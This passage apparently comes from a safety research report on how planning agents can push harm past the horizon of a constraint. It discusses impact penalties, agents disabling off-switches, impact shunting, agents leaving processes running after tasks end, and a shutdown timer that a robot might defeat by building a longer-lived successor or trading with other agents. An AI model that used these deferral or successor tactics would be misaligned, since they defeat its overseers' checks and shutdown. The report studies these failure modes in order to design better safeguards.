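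The comparison with doing nothing would also miss some harms even if predictions were more accurate. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, the comparison doesn't count any late harm that would also follow from the agent's inaction.

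### How much a late break counts

The discount γ determines how far ahead the rollouts effectively look. Suppose the vase breaks n steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and let V be 1 if the agent can reach a state where the vase is intact and 0 if not. In the run that follows the action, V is 1 for the first n terms of the sum and 0 after that, so the rollout value is 1 − γⁿ, compared with 1 in the other run. The penalty is therefore γⁿ times the penalty for breaking the vase at once.

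| Steps until the vase breaks | Share of the full penalty, γ = 0.99 | Share of the full penalty, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 37% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.0045% |

Now suppose that breaking the vase at once would cost the agent 10 points and that getting it out of the way earns 1 point. With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the vase alone if it would break within 229 steps and puts it on the belt if it would take 230 or more. If the designers make the penalty ten times heavier, the limit moves only to 458 steps. In general, for a full penalty P and a gain g, the agent accepts the harm when

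n > ln(P/g) / ln(1/γ).

Each tenfold increase in P adds another 229 steps. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more, extending the original limit to about 2,300 steps, but the model then has to be accurate for ten times as long. Discounting therefore acts as a deadline that comes sooner the more an agent stands to gain.

The agent also faces this penalty only once, at the moment of the action, and damage not counted then is never counted. When the vase is two steps from the end of the belt and a break would count at 98%, doing nothing no longer saves it, so the penalty for doing nothing is zero.

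### The off-switch example

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It rests on the idea that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue many different goals probably also keeps its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and lower its score for any change in how well it could pursue them. In its simplest form the penalty is

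Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best for that goal. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because an agent that dodges being switched off has gained ability at its designers' expense.

Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show why one step of comparison isn't enough. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Disabling the switch at step 1 is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing at step 1 is worth γ/(1 − γ), because Q is calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary goal optimally from step 2 on, which includes disabling the switch at step 2. The difference is 1. But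 an agent that kept doing nothing would shut down and collect no more reward, so the penalty measured against shutdown would be 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, that penalty would be 250, so the one-step penalty is 1/250 of what it should be.

The same reasoning explains why putting the vase on the belt escaped the penalty. An agent pursuing the goal of an intact vase would lift it off the belt at the next step, so putting it there barely reduces the agent's ability to achieve that goal. The one-step comparison therefore relies on somebody dealing with the problem in time. A rollout removes this reliance while it lasts, because the agent does nothing in both branches.

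Turner and colleagues tested the off-switch problem in a grid task where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. Agents that learned by trial and error, without a model of the environment, failed the task for the reason given above. The planning agents had perfect models and compared rollouts up to step 9, in episodes of at most 20 steps.

Krakovna and colleagues object that comparing rollouts at a single later step ignores any effect that comes after it. This is largely right, but Q-values also depend on what can happen after that step. Suppose the rollouts are compared at step 9 and a belt drops the vase at step 11. If an agent trying to keep the vase intact could still lift it off at step 9, the Q-values hardly differ and the later break goes unpenalised. If the vase had already passed into a sealed tunnel by then, no policy could save it and the Q-values would fall.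 The comparison can therefore detect a later break that is already unavoidable at step 9, but it misses one that an agent could still prevent but won't. It also misses effects that are over by step 9, such as a belt that jams for three steps and then clears.

### The hundred-year epoch and impact shunting

Turner's earlier formulation of attainable utility preservation looks much further ahead. It divides the agent's operation into epochs, for example of 100 years, that should be far longer than the period over which people want it to plan. At each step the agent takes the first action of the best plan for the rest of the epoch. The method evaluates an action by assuming that the agent does nothing from then until the plan's end and estimating how well it could pursue other goals after that. It then compares this estimate with the one for skipping the action. The estimates cover a further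 period, the attainable horizon, which has to be at least as long as the epoch. To catch effects that fade, Turner also suggested calculating an immediate version of the penalty and applying the larger of the two.

A hundred years is still a deadline, and Turner himself named a tactic that exploits it, impact shunting, which uses some mechanism to delay an impact until after the epoch ends, or even until after the attainable horizon. In this report's terms, it is displacement with the epoch in place of T. One reader of the proposal similarly argued that, whatever the horizon, an agent that can plan further ahead than the penalty measures can choose an action with a delayed benefit and a small immediate penalty.

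Turner proposed a test he called intent verification, which imposes a penalty of 1.01 on every action that doesn't make the agent's goal more attainable within the epoch than doing nothing would. That penalty is enough to rule out any action, because scores for the goal run from 0 to 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty. An agent whose goal is a pink car gains nothing towards that goal by building a mechanism that delays a side effect for a century, so it could never build one. Turner expected this to work if each action was small enough. Larger actions, such as going to a shop and buying food, could combine the delay with something useful. For those, he suggested allowing only actions that the agent would rank at or near the top if it faced no penalty.

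This should stop an agent from adding a delay as a separate step, but it works less well when the delay is part of the method. Each step of laying the light membrane advances the builder's job and so passes the first test, but the roof still leaks in month 30. The stricter version would allow only the most profitable plan, the thin felt. That excludes the light membrane, but it also excludes the sound roof with welded seams, so the builder must choose between felt that leaks in month 8 and no roof. Turner accepted that even the first test might be too strict, and preferred that to one that was too lax. The stricter test also depends on delay lowering a plan's score. If the delayed version of a plan scores as well as the undelayed one, both rank at the top, and the agent may choose the delayed one.

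Turner left another problem open. The penalty captures less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent may do better to wait, as the agent in the Last Moment problem did. An endless epoch wouldn't help, because the small reference action that sets the scale of the penalty would probably count as having no impact. A window that always covers the next 100 years would make the agent's plans inconsistent from one step to the next. People might address this by committing in advance to shut down any agent that stays idle for a long time and then resumes, but Turner asked how far anyone could trust this approach.

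Later work tested attainable utility preservation on a larger scale without settling these questions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the method limited side effects in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, with little loss in task performance. He also says that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

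### Processes that outlive the task

Deployed AI agents already leave processes behind, although the reported cases look like poor housekeeping rather than strategy. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and permission to run commands, and had twenty AI researchers probe them for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and a scheduler. In one case study, researchers tried four times to draw agents into endless loops:

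| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Check for recently changed files until nothing changes | The agent waited about three minutes and stopped |
| Write the time of the last check into a file and watch whether it goes out of date | The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition |
| Compare notes with another agent | The conversation ended after about six minutes |
| Reply to everything another agent posts | The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), and one agent created a scheduled job with no end date |

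Two of the four attempts left a total of three processes running. After starting the two scripts, the agent said the setup was complete. When a researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly listed wasted resources and the difficulty of shutting the scripts down among the problems, but it didn't stop the ones it had already started.

The researchers were trying to cause loops, and four attempts are too few to estimate how often agents leave processes behind in ordinary use. The agents also had no reason to defer anything, since no constraint expired when the task ended and they gained nothing from the processes. Leaving the processes behind was therefore closer to neglect than to displacement. Shapira and colleagues also found that scheduled jobs frequently failed to run, partly because of bugs in the framework, and that agents very rarely scheduled work for themselves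 without explicit instructions.

The software around a model can also leave tasks running. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) reports thirteen experiments on three command-line coding assistants: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. An assistant's identifier for a background task can refer to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself, so a command to stop the task can report success while the process keeps running. Codex CLI's stop command was precise, however. The paper also found that resuming a saved session can keep a scheduled task alive. The experiments tested whether a safeguard held, so they don't give a failure rate.

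These cases matter to the argument for deferral because an agent with access to a scheduler can already act after it stops, and a long delay takes hardly more effort to set up than a short one.

Li and colleagues propose that a task's identifier should cover a process and everything it starts, and that a resumed session should ask the user again before it restores a schedule. With reliable identifiers, at T people could list everything still running or due to run. In the toy room, the list would include the sweeping robot but not the vase behind the door. It would show only that the robot will start at step 40, so somebody would still have to work out what the robot will do to the vase.

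## Damage that builds up slowly

Listing everything still running at T helps less against accumulation than against a delayed trigger, because the small effects on the list may all look harmless individually. For example, in a roof with too few air vents, the rooms below add a little moisture to the timbers every week, and the air carries only some of it away. No single week's moisture matters, but the wood rots once the total passes a certain level.

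### A stock that fills and drains

Call the moisture in the timbers a stock, S. At each step the stock loses a fraction δ of what it holds and gains an amount e:

S(t + 1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + e.

Moisture that arrived k steps ago has shrunk to (1 − δ)ᵏ of its original amount. Adding up everything that has arrived since the timbers were dry gives

S(t) = e · (1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) / δ.

As t grows, the stock climbs towards e/δ and never passes it. If harm begins above a level X, a rate e is safe for ever as long as e ≤ δX. A check that stops at T is weaker. Because the stock only rises, the check needs only S(T) ≤ X, which allows any rate up to δX / (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ). Dividing this limit by δX gives the excess factor, which is how many times the permanently safe rate the check will pass:

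1 / (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ).

If X = 100, δ = 1% and T = 30, only 1 unit a step is sustainable, but the check allows 3.84. At that rate the stock reaches 100 at step 30, exceeds it at step 31 and eventually levels off near 384. The table shows how the result depends on δ and T.

| Loss per step, δ | T | Sustainable rate | Rate the check passes | Excess factor | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 20 | 20.02 | 1.001 | 100.1 |
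| 1% | 30 | 1 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 384 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.1 | 3.38 | 33.8 | 3,382 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 3.33 | no limit | no limit |

With δ = 20%, half the moisture drains away in just over three steps. By step 30 the stock has almost reached its final level, so a short check covers nearly all of the build-up. With δ = 1%, half takes 69 steps to drain, and at step 30 the stock is only about a quarter of the way to its final level. Keeping the excess below 5% requires a T of roughly 3/δ, which is 14 steps for a loss of 20%, 303 steps for 1% and more than 3,000 for 0.1%. If nothing drains, no T is long enough. Slow draining also makes the damage last longer. If the inflow stopped once the stock had reached 384, it would take 134 steps for the stock to fall below 100 with δ = 1%, but only seven with δ = 20%.

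The rate of loss is also hard to measure in a short time. With e = 1, the stock at step 30 is 26.0 if δ is 1% and 27.9 if δ is 0.5%. Few inspectors would notice the difference, but the first stock levels off at 100 and the second at 200.

A planner can defer harm past the deadline by raising the inflow or lowering δ, the fraction of the stock removed each step. Suppose the rooms under a roof add 3 units of moisture to its timbers each step and good vents remove 3% of the stock, so the stock levels off at 100. If a builder saves money on vents and δ falls to 0.5%, the stock levels off at 600 instead. At step 30 the two roofs hold 60 and 84 units, and both pass. The second roof crosses 100 at step 37.

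Suppose the planner earns more from a higher e, must choose one rate and keep to it, and would choose 10 without a constraint. The stock would cross 100 at step 11. Under a check to T = 30, the planner cuts the rate to 3.84 and the stock crosses at step 31. Under a check to T = 100, it cuts the rate to 1.58 and the stock crosses at step 101. The harm moves with T, so this is displacement. In this case a longer check also makes the harm smaller, because the eventual stock falls from 1,000 with no check to 384 and then 158. If the planner had no use for a rate above 2, the stock would cross at step 69 under any T up to 68, which is neglect.

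This result depends on the assumption of a single fixed rate. A planner free to vary the rate would add 100 units at the first step and 1 at each later step, for a total of 129 by step 30 instead of 115. If the rate then stays at 1, the stock never passes 100. So the danger comes mainly from rates that a planner sets early and that outlast it, such as a rate determined by the number of vents in a roof.

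### Running down a reserve

The same equation describes a reserve that refills, such as an aquifer, if S is the shortfall below full. Each step's pumping adds e to the shortfall, and the ground refills a fraction δ of it. If the aquifer holds 500 units when full and wells fail below 400, then X is 100 and every number in the table still applies. With δ = 1%, a 30-step check allows pumping at nearly four times the rate the aquifer can sustain.

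A planner may also run down a reserve that no constraint protects, simply because its planning period ends. Suppose the owner of a hydroelectric dam plans one year at a time, and a unit of water earns between £40 and £90 depending on the month. Water still behind the dam on 31 December earns nothing in the plan, so the owner uses all of it by then, even at £40 a unit, although it might have earned £70 in January. Investment stops for the same reason. If a machine costs £10,000 and brings in £3,000 a year, a factory owner with a ten-year plan will buy one at the start of year 7, with four years left, but not at the start of year 8. The owner then buys no machines for the last three years of the plan, even if they mean to keep the factory open.

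In operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems such as production and transport, this is called the end-of-horizon effect. *A Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Model for Adaptive Biomass Processing Operation under Uncertainty* (2021) uses the name and cites a 2011 paper by Shapiro. Control theorists describe the same behaviour as the last part of a turnpike. In many problems, the best plan moves to the best steady state, stays near it for most of the period and leaves it near the end. The economist Robert Dorfman and colleagues named the pattern in 1958 after a toll highway, which is worth joining on a long journey even if it adds miles at either end. A plan may leave the turnpike because its end point is fixed, but *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) points out that it may also leave because doing so lowers the total cost.

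The survey *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) includes a fishery example. The fish density x changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate and can't exceed 5. The plan minimises the total of x + 2u − 2xu, where 2xu is the income from the catch. The best steady state has x = 2.75 and u = 2.25. While the fishery stays at that steady state, one more unit of fish in the water is worth about 1.27 under the plan, but at the closing date it is worth nothing.

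In the solution, the boats fish at the maximum rate of 5 for the last 0.23 units of time, and the density x falls from 2.75 to 1.68. They earn nearly 80% more during that time than they would by carrying on as before. The plan easily satisfies the constraint that x must never fall below 0.1. A longer planning period delays the final burst of fishing but doesn't change its length. The timing of the burst depends on when the objective ends, as it did for the hopping robot's dive, so the burst would happen even if the constraint lasted longer than the plan.

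### Putting a value on what is left

The standard correction is to add the value of whatever remains at the end to the plan's score. If the dam's owner credits each unit of leftover water with £70, they stop selling water for less than that. If the fishery's plan credits each unit of fish with 1.27, the crews have no reason to change their fishing rate at the end. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) supports this by proving, for its class of problems, that cutting a plan off early changes nothing as long as the shortened plan counts the full future value of the state it ends in.

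Finding that value exactly means solving the part of the problem that the planner cut off, so planners use approximations. For one family of problems, *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2018) shows that a good approximation is enough for efficient control, and that the turnpike property makes it possible to construct one.

Putting the wrong value on the final stock also distorts the plan. In a second version of the fishery, Faulwasser and Grüne gave the final stock a large value, and the best plan built up fish at the end, which raised its running costs. In a third version, they required a final density of 3, although the best steady density was 3.64, and the plan ran the stock down to meet the requirement. In general, the plan leaves the turnpike whenever the end conditions don't match those of the steady state.

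Planners can also avoid reaching the end of a plan through rolling-horizon planning, in which they plan some way ahead, carry out the first part and then plan again. A fishery that always looks 1 unit of time ahead never reaches the final 0.23 units, when its burst would begin, whereas one that looks only 0.2 ahead starts its burst at once. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) proposes choosing the look-ahead afresh each time based on the system's state. For problems with no end date, *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives a sufficient look-ahead proportional to 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the factor by which the planner discounts each further step. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies this look-ahead by ten, just as cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the T needed in the roof example by ten.

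A safety check should evaluate the whole state at T, including whatever is still flowing. Two roofs can both hold 100 units of moisture at step 30. If one takes in 1 unit a step from then on, it stays sound, and if the other takes in 3.84, it rots. A check that measured only the moisture would treat the two alike. An inspector who knows e and δ can check whether e/δ is below X, which covers all later steps without simulating them. As with the method that kept the hopping robot upright, this works only as well as the prediction behind it, and 30 steps of data may not be enough to estimate δ.

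### Code that gets harder to change

The best recent measurements of slowly accumulating damage come from software. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick change creates later. Code can pass every automatic test and still get harder to change with each addition.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python source code, then has to add two more languages, then pattern matching, then automatic fixes, then three further languages. At each checkpoint it receives a new specification and the files it left last time, but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

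They tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that is in functions with more than 10 independent paths, where each function's complexity is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Average erosion was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 programs from public repositories. It rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 per change in those repositories. The comparison of growth rates probably exaggerates the gap, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a change in a repository may touch only a few lines.

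Telling agents which bad patterns to avoid lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% on three OpenAI models, but had little effect on how fast quality declined. This is a clear case of neglect rather than deferral, because the agents had no quality score to satisfy and so no reason to hold damage back until a particular date. Some of the damage was also visible, since even the best model passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. To test for displacement, researchers could penalise erosion at only the first four checkpoints and check whether it jumps at the fifth.

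Erosion matters only if it makes later work harder, and the evidence on that conflicts. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real programs, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. The same agent then attempted a further task on both the rewritten code and the human original. It usually did worse on the agent's code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64.3% of the time. Complexity and similar measures mostly didn't explain the gap. The clearest signs of a problem were subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

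*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. One attempt in each pair started from the developers' earlier changes and the other from the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work, but two-thirds of those starting points already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task wasn't already solved, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +6.1). This suggests that most of the later harm comes from faults that a full set of tests at the deadline would have caught, but the agents never saw those tests.

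The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of code. Half the programs used by Pan and colleagues had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and the typical change was 17 lines. Patel and colleagues measured the largest drop on longer changes to professional programs, where subtle faults have more chances to cause problems. Neither study gave the agents a deadline after which quality stopped counting, so any harm in them is also neglect.

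Early gains and late costs are easier to see outside the laboratory. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with changes in 1,380 similar projects over the same months. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed up. Much of the extra complexity came from having more code. After adjusting for size, Cursor increased complexity by about 9%.

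He et al. estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel out the gain in speed, which they think is unlikely. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. This is also neglect, because the benefit came before the cost and nobody had to meet a quality target by a set date.

A short follow-up can entirely miss damage that accumulates. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then extended that code without AI, and those who worked on the AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in the time they took or the quality of their code. This is good evidence about a single round of changes made with the assistants of late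 2024, before coding agents were common, but it can't show what happens over 20 rounds.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that, in live projects, the same code by the coding agent Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner, depending on the method. In one project, people or agents later modified 17.2% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93.2% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73.3% (of only 30 lines) and 1.3%. People did most of the upkeep, making almost nine in ten of the later changes to agent code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes from a set of 37,623 proposals for 90 days and found that on several measures agents differed more from each other than from humans. The 90-day follow-up also has a cutoff, so it would miss damage that builds up slowly enough to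 appear later.

The benchmark *SWE-CI* (2026) scores an agent by whether the code still works after future modifications, so early decisions that make later work easier raise the score. An agent trained on such a score would have a reason to keep its code easy to change, at least for as many modifications as the score covers.

### Advertising and users' response

Google ran into the same problem with advertising more than a decade ago. Websites usually test a change by showing the new version to one group of users and the old version to another, and comparing the results. Showing more ads brings in more clicks immediately, but over the following months users may learn to ignore ads, and a two-week test mostly misses this.

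It is hard to separate the slow change in users from the immediate effect of the extra ads, which also varies with the seasons and with other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. In the first, the test ends and both groups go back to seeing identical ads, so any remaining difference must come from what the earlier ads did to the users. In the second, a fresh set of users gets the new version each day, and the experimenters compare them with people who have had it all along. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, so the comparison shows the change while it is happening.

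In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) followed ten changes to the amount and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Hohnhold and O'Brien report that the direction of the change depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen and clicked. If users moved 2% of the remaining distance each day (an invented figure), a 14-day test would measure 25% of the eventual change and a 90-day test 84%. The studies in the paper usually lasted about three months.

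Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to count the long-term effect of showing an ad, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they were writing from inside the company and give no revenue figures. The original problem looks like neglect. Short tests missed users' response to the ads because it develops slowly, and nothing suggests that anyone chose ads whose harm would appear just after a test ended. Google also had a strong reason to correct the error, because it loses money when people stop clicking.

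LinkedIn has studied the same response. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed experiments to see how members' behaviour changes over time with different ads. On large platforms, harm can also accumulate across many separate decisions. Facebook runs thousands of tests a day, and a thousand changes that each lose 0.01% of users' activity would together lose 9.5%, although hardly any single test could detect a loss that small. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that the company therefore keeps a holdout group of users who get none of the changes and compares everyone else with them. The comparison shows the total damage even if nobody knows which change caused it, but only after users have felt it.

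## Commitments that fall due after the deadline

A planner can also get something now by promising to do something after the deadline. The moisture in a roof can at least be measured at T, but a promise leaves no trace except in a contract or in somebody's expectations, so an inspector who examines the world at T can miss it.

### Borrowing past the deadline

Suppose a planner has 20 units of money and a constraint that requires its balance to stay above zero through step T = 30. At step 0 it borrows 100 at 5% interest per step, agrees to repay it all at step 31, and immediately spends the 100 on something that advances its goal. Its balance is 20 at every step the constraint covers. At step 31 it owes 100 × 1.05³¹, or about 454, but has only 20.

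The harm is the unpaid 434, which falls on the lender or on whoever has to cover the planner's debts. Borrowing itself isn't the harm, because a planner that invested the 100 at 6% a step would have 609 by step 31 and could repay the loan with 155 left over.

A longer constraint horizon makes this harm larger.

| T | Loan falls due at step | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 171 |
| 30 | 31 | 454 |
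| 60 | 61 | 1,961 |
| 100 | 101 | 13,808 |

In the roof example, extending the check reduced the eventual damage because the planner had to add moisture more slowly. A debt, however, grows during the wait. If the planner's goal never counts the repayment, the planner loses nothing by delaying it, so no T is long enough to stop it from deferring repayment past the deadline.

The main obstacle to such a plan is the lender, who still cares about money at step 31 and would refuse the loan after looking at the planner's accounts. The plan therefore needs a lender who can't see the problem or doesn't mind it. One common reason not to mind is that someone else is liable. If a software agent signs on behalf of a company, the company owes the money, so the lender checks the company's credit and ignores the agent's plans.

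### Counting what the planner owes

An obvious fix is to require that assets cover liabilities at T, much as a plan for a dam can assign a value to the water left at the end. The loan stands at 432 at step 30, so the planner with a balance of 20 fails the check. It could pass only by investing the borrowed money at a return of nearly 5% a step.

This works because the loan contract states an amount and a date, but other promises state neither. Suppose that instead of borrowing, the planner gets a discount worth 100 from a supplier by implying that the planner's owner will buy only from that supplier after step 30, at 20% above the market price. If nobody writes this down, the list of liabilities is empty. The owner can break the promise later, but might then face a lawsuit or get a reputation for bad faith.

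A liability can also be recorded at the wrong value. Suppose the planner earns a fee of 40 for guaranteeing a neighbour's debt of 1,000, due at step 40. An accountant who thinks the neighbour has a 2% chance of defaulting records a liability of 20, so the planner looks 20 better off. If the true chance is 10%, the guarantee costs 100 on average and the planner is 60 worse off.

Accountants make such errors in both directions, but the errors don't cancel out if the planner chooses which contracts to sign. Suppose 100 guarantees are on offer, each with a true cost of 100, and the accountant's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate will be about 75. A planner that searches for the best deal will sign that guarantee, so the books will understate its liability by about a quarter. This is another example of the nearest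 unblocked strategy, except that the planner exploits errors in the accountant's estimates instead of a gap in a list of banned drugs.

### The shutdown timer

In the loan example, the planner's own goal ignored the repayment. davidad's shutdown timer creates this kind of indifference on purpose, in the hope of making an AI system safer. Theorists usually assume that an agent collects reward by the same rule forever, with later rewards discounted. Such an agent loses all its future reward if somebody switches it off, and Turner proved that for most reward functions of this kind the best policy tends to avoid shutdown. davidad's alternative gives the agent a clock and a time limit. Until the limit, the agent earns a bounded reward for its task. If it is still running after that, it receives a penalty larger than everything it could have earned.

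Suppose a laundry robot can earn between 0 and 1 for each second of a ten-minute job, for a total of at most 600, and that the penalty for running over is 600K. A plan with probability q of failing to shut the robot down in time scores at most 600 − 600Kq. A plan certain to shut it down in time scores at least 0, so the best plan must have q no greater than 1/K. With K = 1,000, the best plan shuts the robot down in time at least 99.9% of the time.

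The robot has no reason to tamper with its clock, because it judges tampering by its present reward, and a wrong clock would make it run past the deadline and incur the penalty. A timer is also easier to get right than an off-switch, because time passes whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to manipulate. An agent with an off-switch may try to stop people pressing it, or try to make them press it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI, looked for a design that would do neither and reportedly gave up.

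A robot on a ten-minute timer, like a planner whose goal counts nothing after Friday, has no use for a world takeover that needs at least a day, but it may still want power it can get quickly. If it could spend two of its ten minutes making itself safe from interruption, it would lose a fifth of its folding time, which is worthwhile if it thinks an early shutdown is more than 20% likely. davidad also warns that a robot trained to imitate people would copy their long-term plans.

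### Buyers with longer horizons

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that other agents may care about what happens after the ten minutes. Such an agent would help the robot now in exchange for resources later. The robot might therefore build a second AI that lasts beyond the ten minutes, have it seize a large amount of resources, and trade them for help with the folding.

The trade has the same form as the loan. A buyer who discounts at 5% a step will pay up to 100 now for a favour worth 454 at step 31. The robot's goal gives no weight to step 31, but the buyer's does, so the robot can be paid within its ten minutes for a favour that falls due later. A short objective horizon therefore makes a planner indifferent to late events only while nobody is willing to pay for them. The successor matters because the robot will be off when the favour falls due, and a buyer won't pay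 unless something will be there to carry it out.

davidad agreed and added the problem to his list of caveats. He replied that the timer does nothing about incentives already present in the environment, and only avoids the extra ones that come from rewarding an agent forever. That is a fair defence of the timer, but it leaves the successor in place. Ruling it out would take a separate constraint on what the robot may leave behind, and that constraint would have to count harm well after the ten minutes are over.

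Another commenter pointed out that the buyer needn't have a long horizon either. Suppose robot A runs from minute 0 to 10, robot B from 5 to 15 and robot C from 10 to 20. At minute 7, B helps A with the folding and in return gets the key to a storeroom, which it can use until minute 15. At minute 12, B gives C the key in exchange for help. None of the three cares about anything after its own shutdown, yet together they keep control of the storeroom for as long as new robots arrive. A different commenter noted that a time-limited agent has no reason to put a time limit on the successors it builds. Nobody replied to either comment.

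### Influence after shutdown

The timer also gives the robot a reason to plan for what happens after the deadline. A commenter asked what the robot would do if it couldn't be sure it had really shut down. Because running past the deadline is penalized so heavily, it might arrange for something else to stay behind and finish switching it off, and that something would need enough control of the surroundings to succeed.

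davidad answered that his proof assumes some plan that shuts the robot down with certainty, in which case it needs no insurance. He conceded that cosmic rays, for example, make perfect reliability unrealistic. But if the penalty isn't too large, he thought, a tiny chance of failure wouldn't justify the cost of a successor.

The penalty can be too large as well as too small. Suppose an ordinary shutdown fails one time in a million. The robot would then value insurance that removed this risk at a millionth of the penalty. The table gives this value in seconds of perfect folding.

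| K | Shutdown probability the penalty guarantees | Value of insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 50% | 0.0012 seconds |
| 1,000 | at least 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | at least 99.9999% | 600 seconds |

If K is a million, the robot would give up the whole job to be sure of shutting down. If K is 2, it would give up little of the job for that purpose, but the penalty guarantees very little.

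The commenter objected that a careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly zero to failure, so no plan is certain to shut down. davidad's reply also assumes that the robot has something better to do with its time. A robot that finishes with half its time left will pursue whatever expected reward remains, however small, including the 0.6 seconds. The commenter suggested combining the timer with a goal that is satisfied once the result is good enough. davidad thought that was promising, perhaps with a rule that the robot should then use as little energy as possible, and said he would think about it more. An energy rule would count against building a successor, which takes more energy than doing nothing, but it might not deter the robot from asking somebody else to build one.

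### Risks that usually show up later

Some commitments fall due only if a particular event happens. If the event has a 10% chance of happening each year, a planner that has promised to pay for it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without paying.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of Oz, a manager with no skill who raises $100 million for a five-year investment fund. He charges the customary 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above that of government bonds. He sells contracts for $100,000 each that pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens by the end of the year. The fund's money, including the proceeds from these sales, is enough to cover 111 contracts, and he puts it all into Treasury bills that yield 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund gains 15.5%, and investors keep 11.2% after fees. If it does,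 the buyers take everything except about $4.5 million of interest.

On average, the investors earn roughly the Treasury bill rate before fees and almost nothing after them. Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over the five years, and the fund has a 59% chance of closing on time without anyone discovering how it worked.

A constraint that capped the probability of a crash by year 5 at 5% would stop this version. But Oz could then sell contracts on an event with a 1% chance each year, and his fund would satisfy the constraint for the same reason as the vase behind the door.

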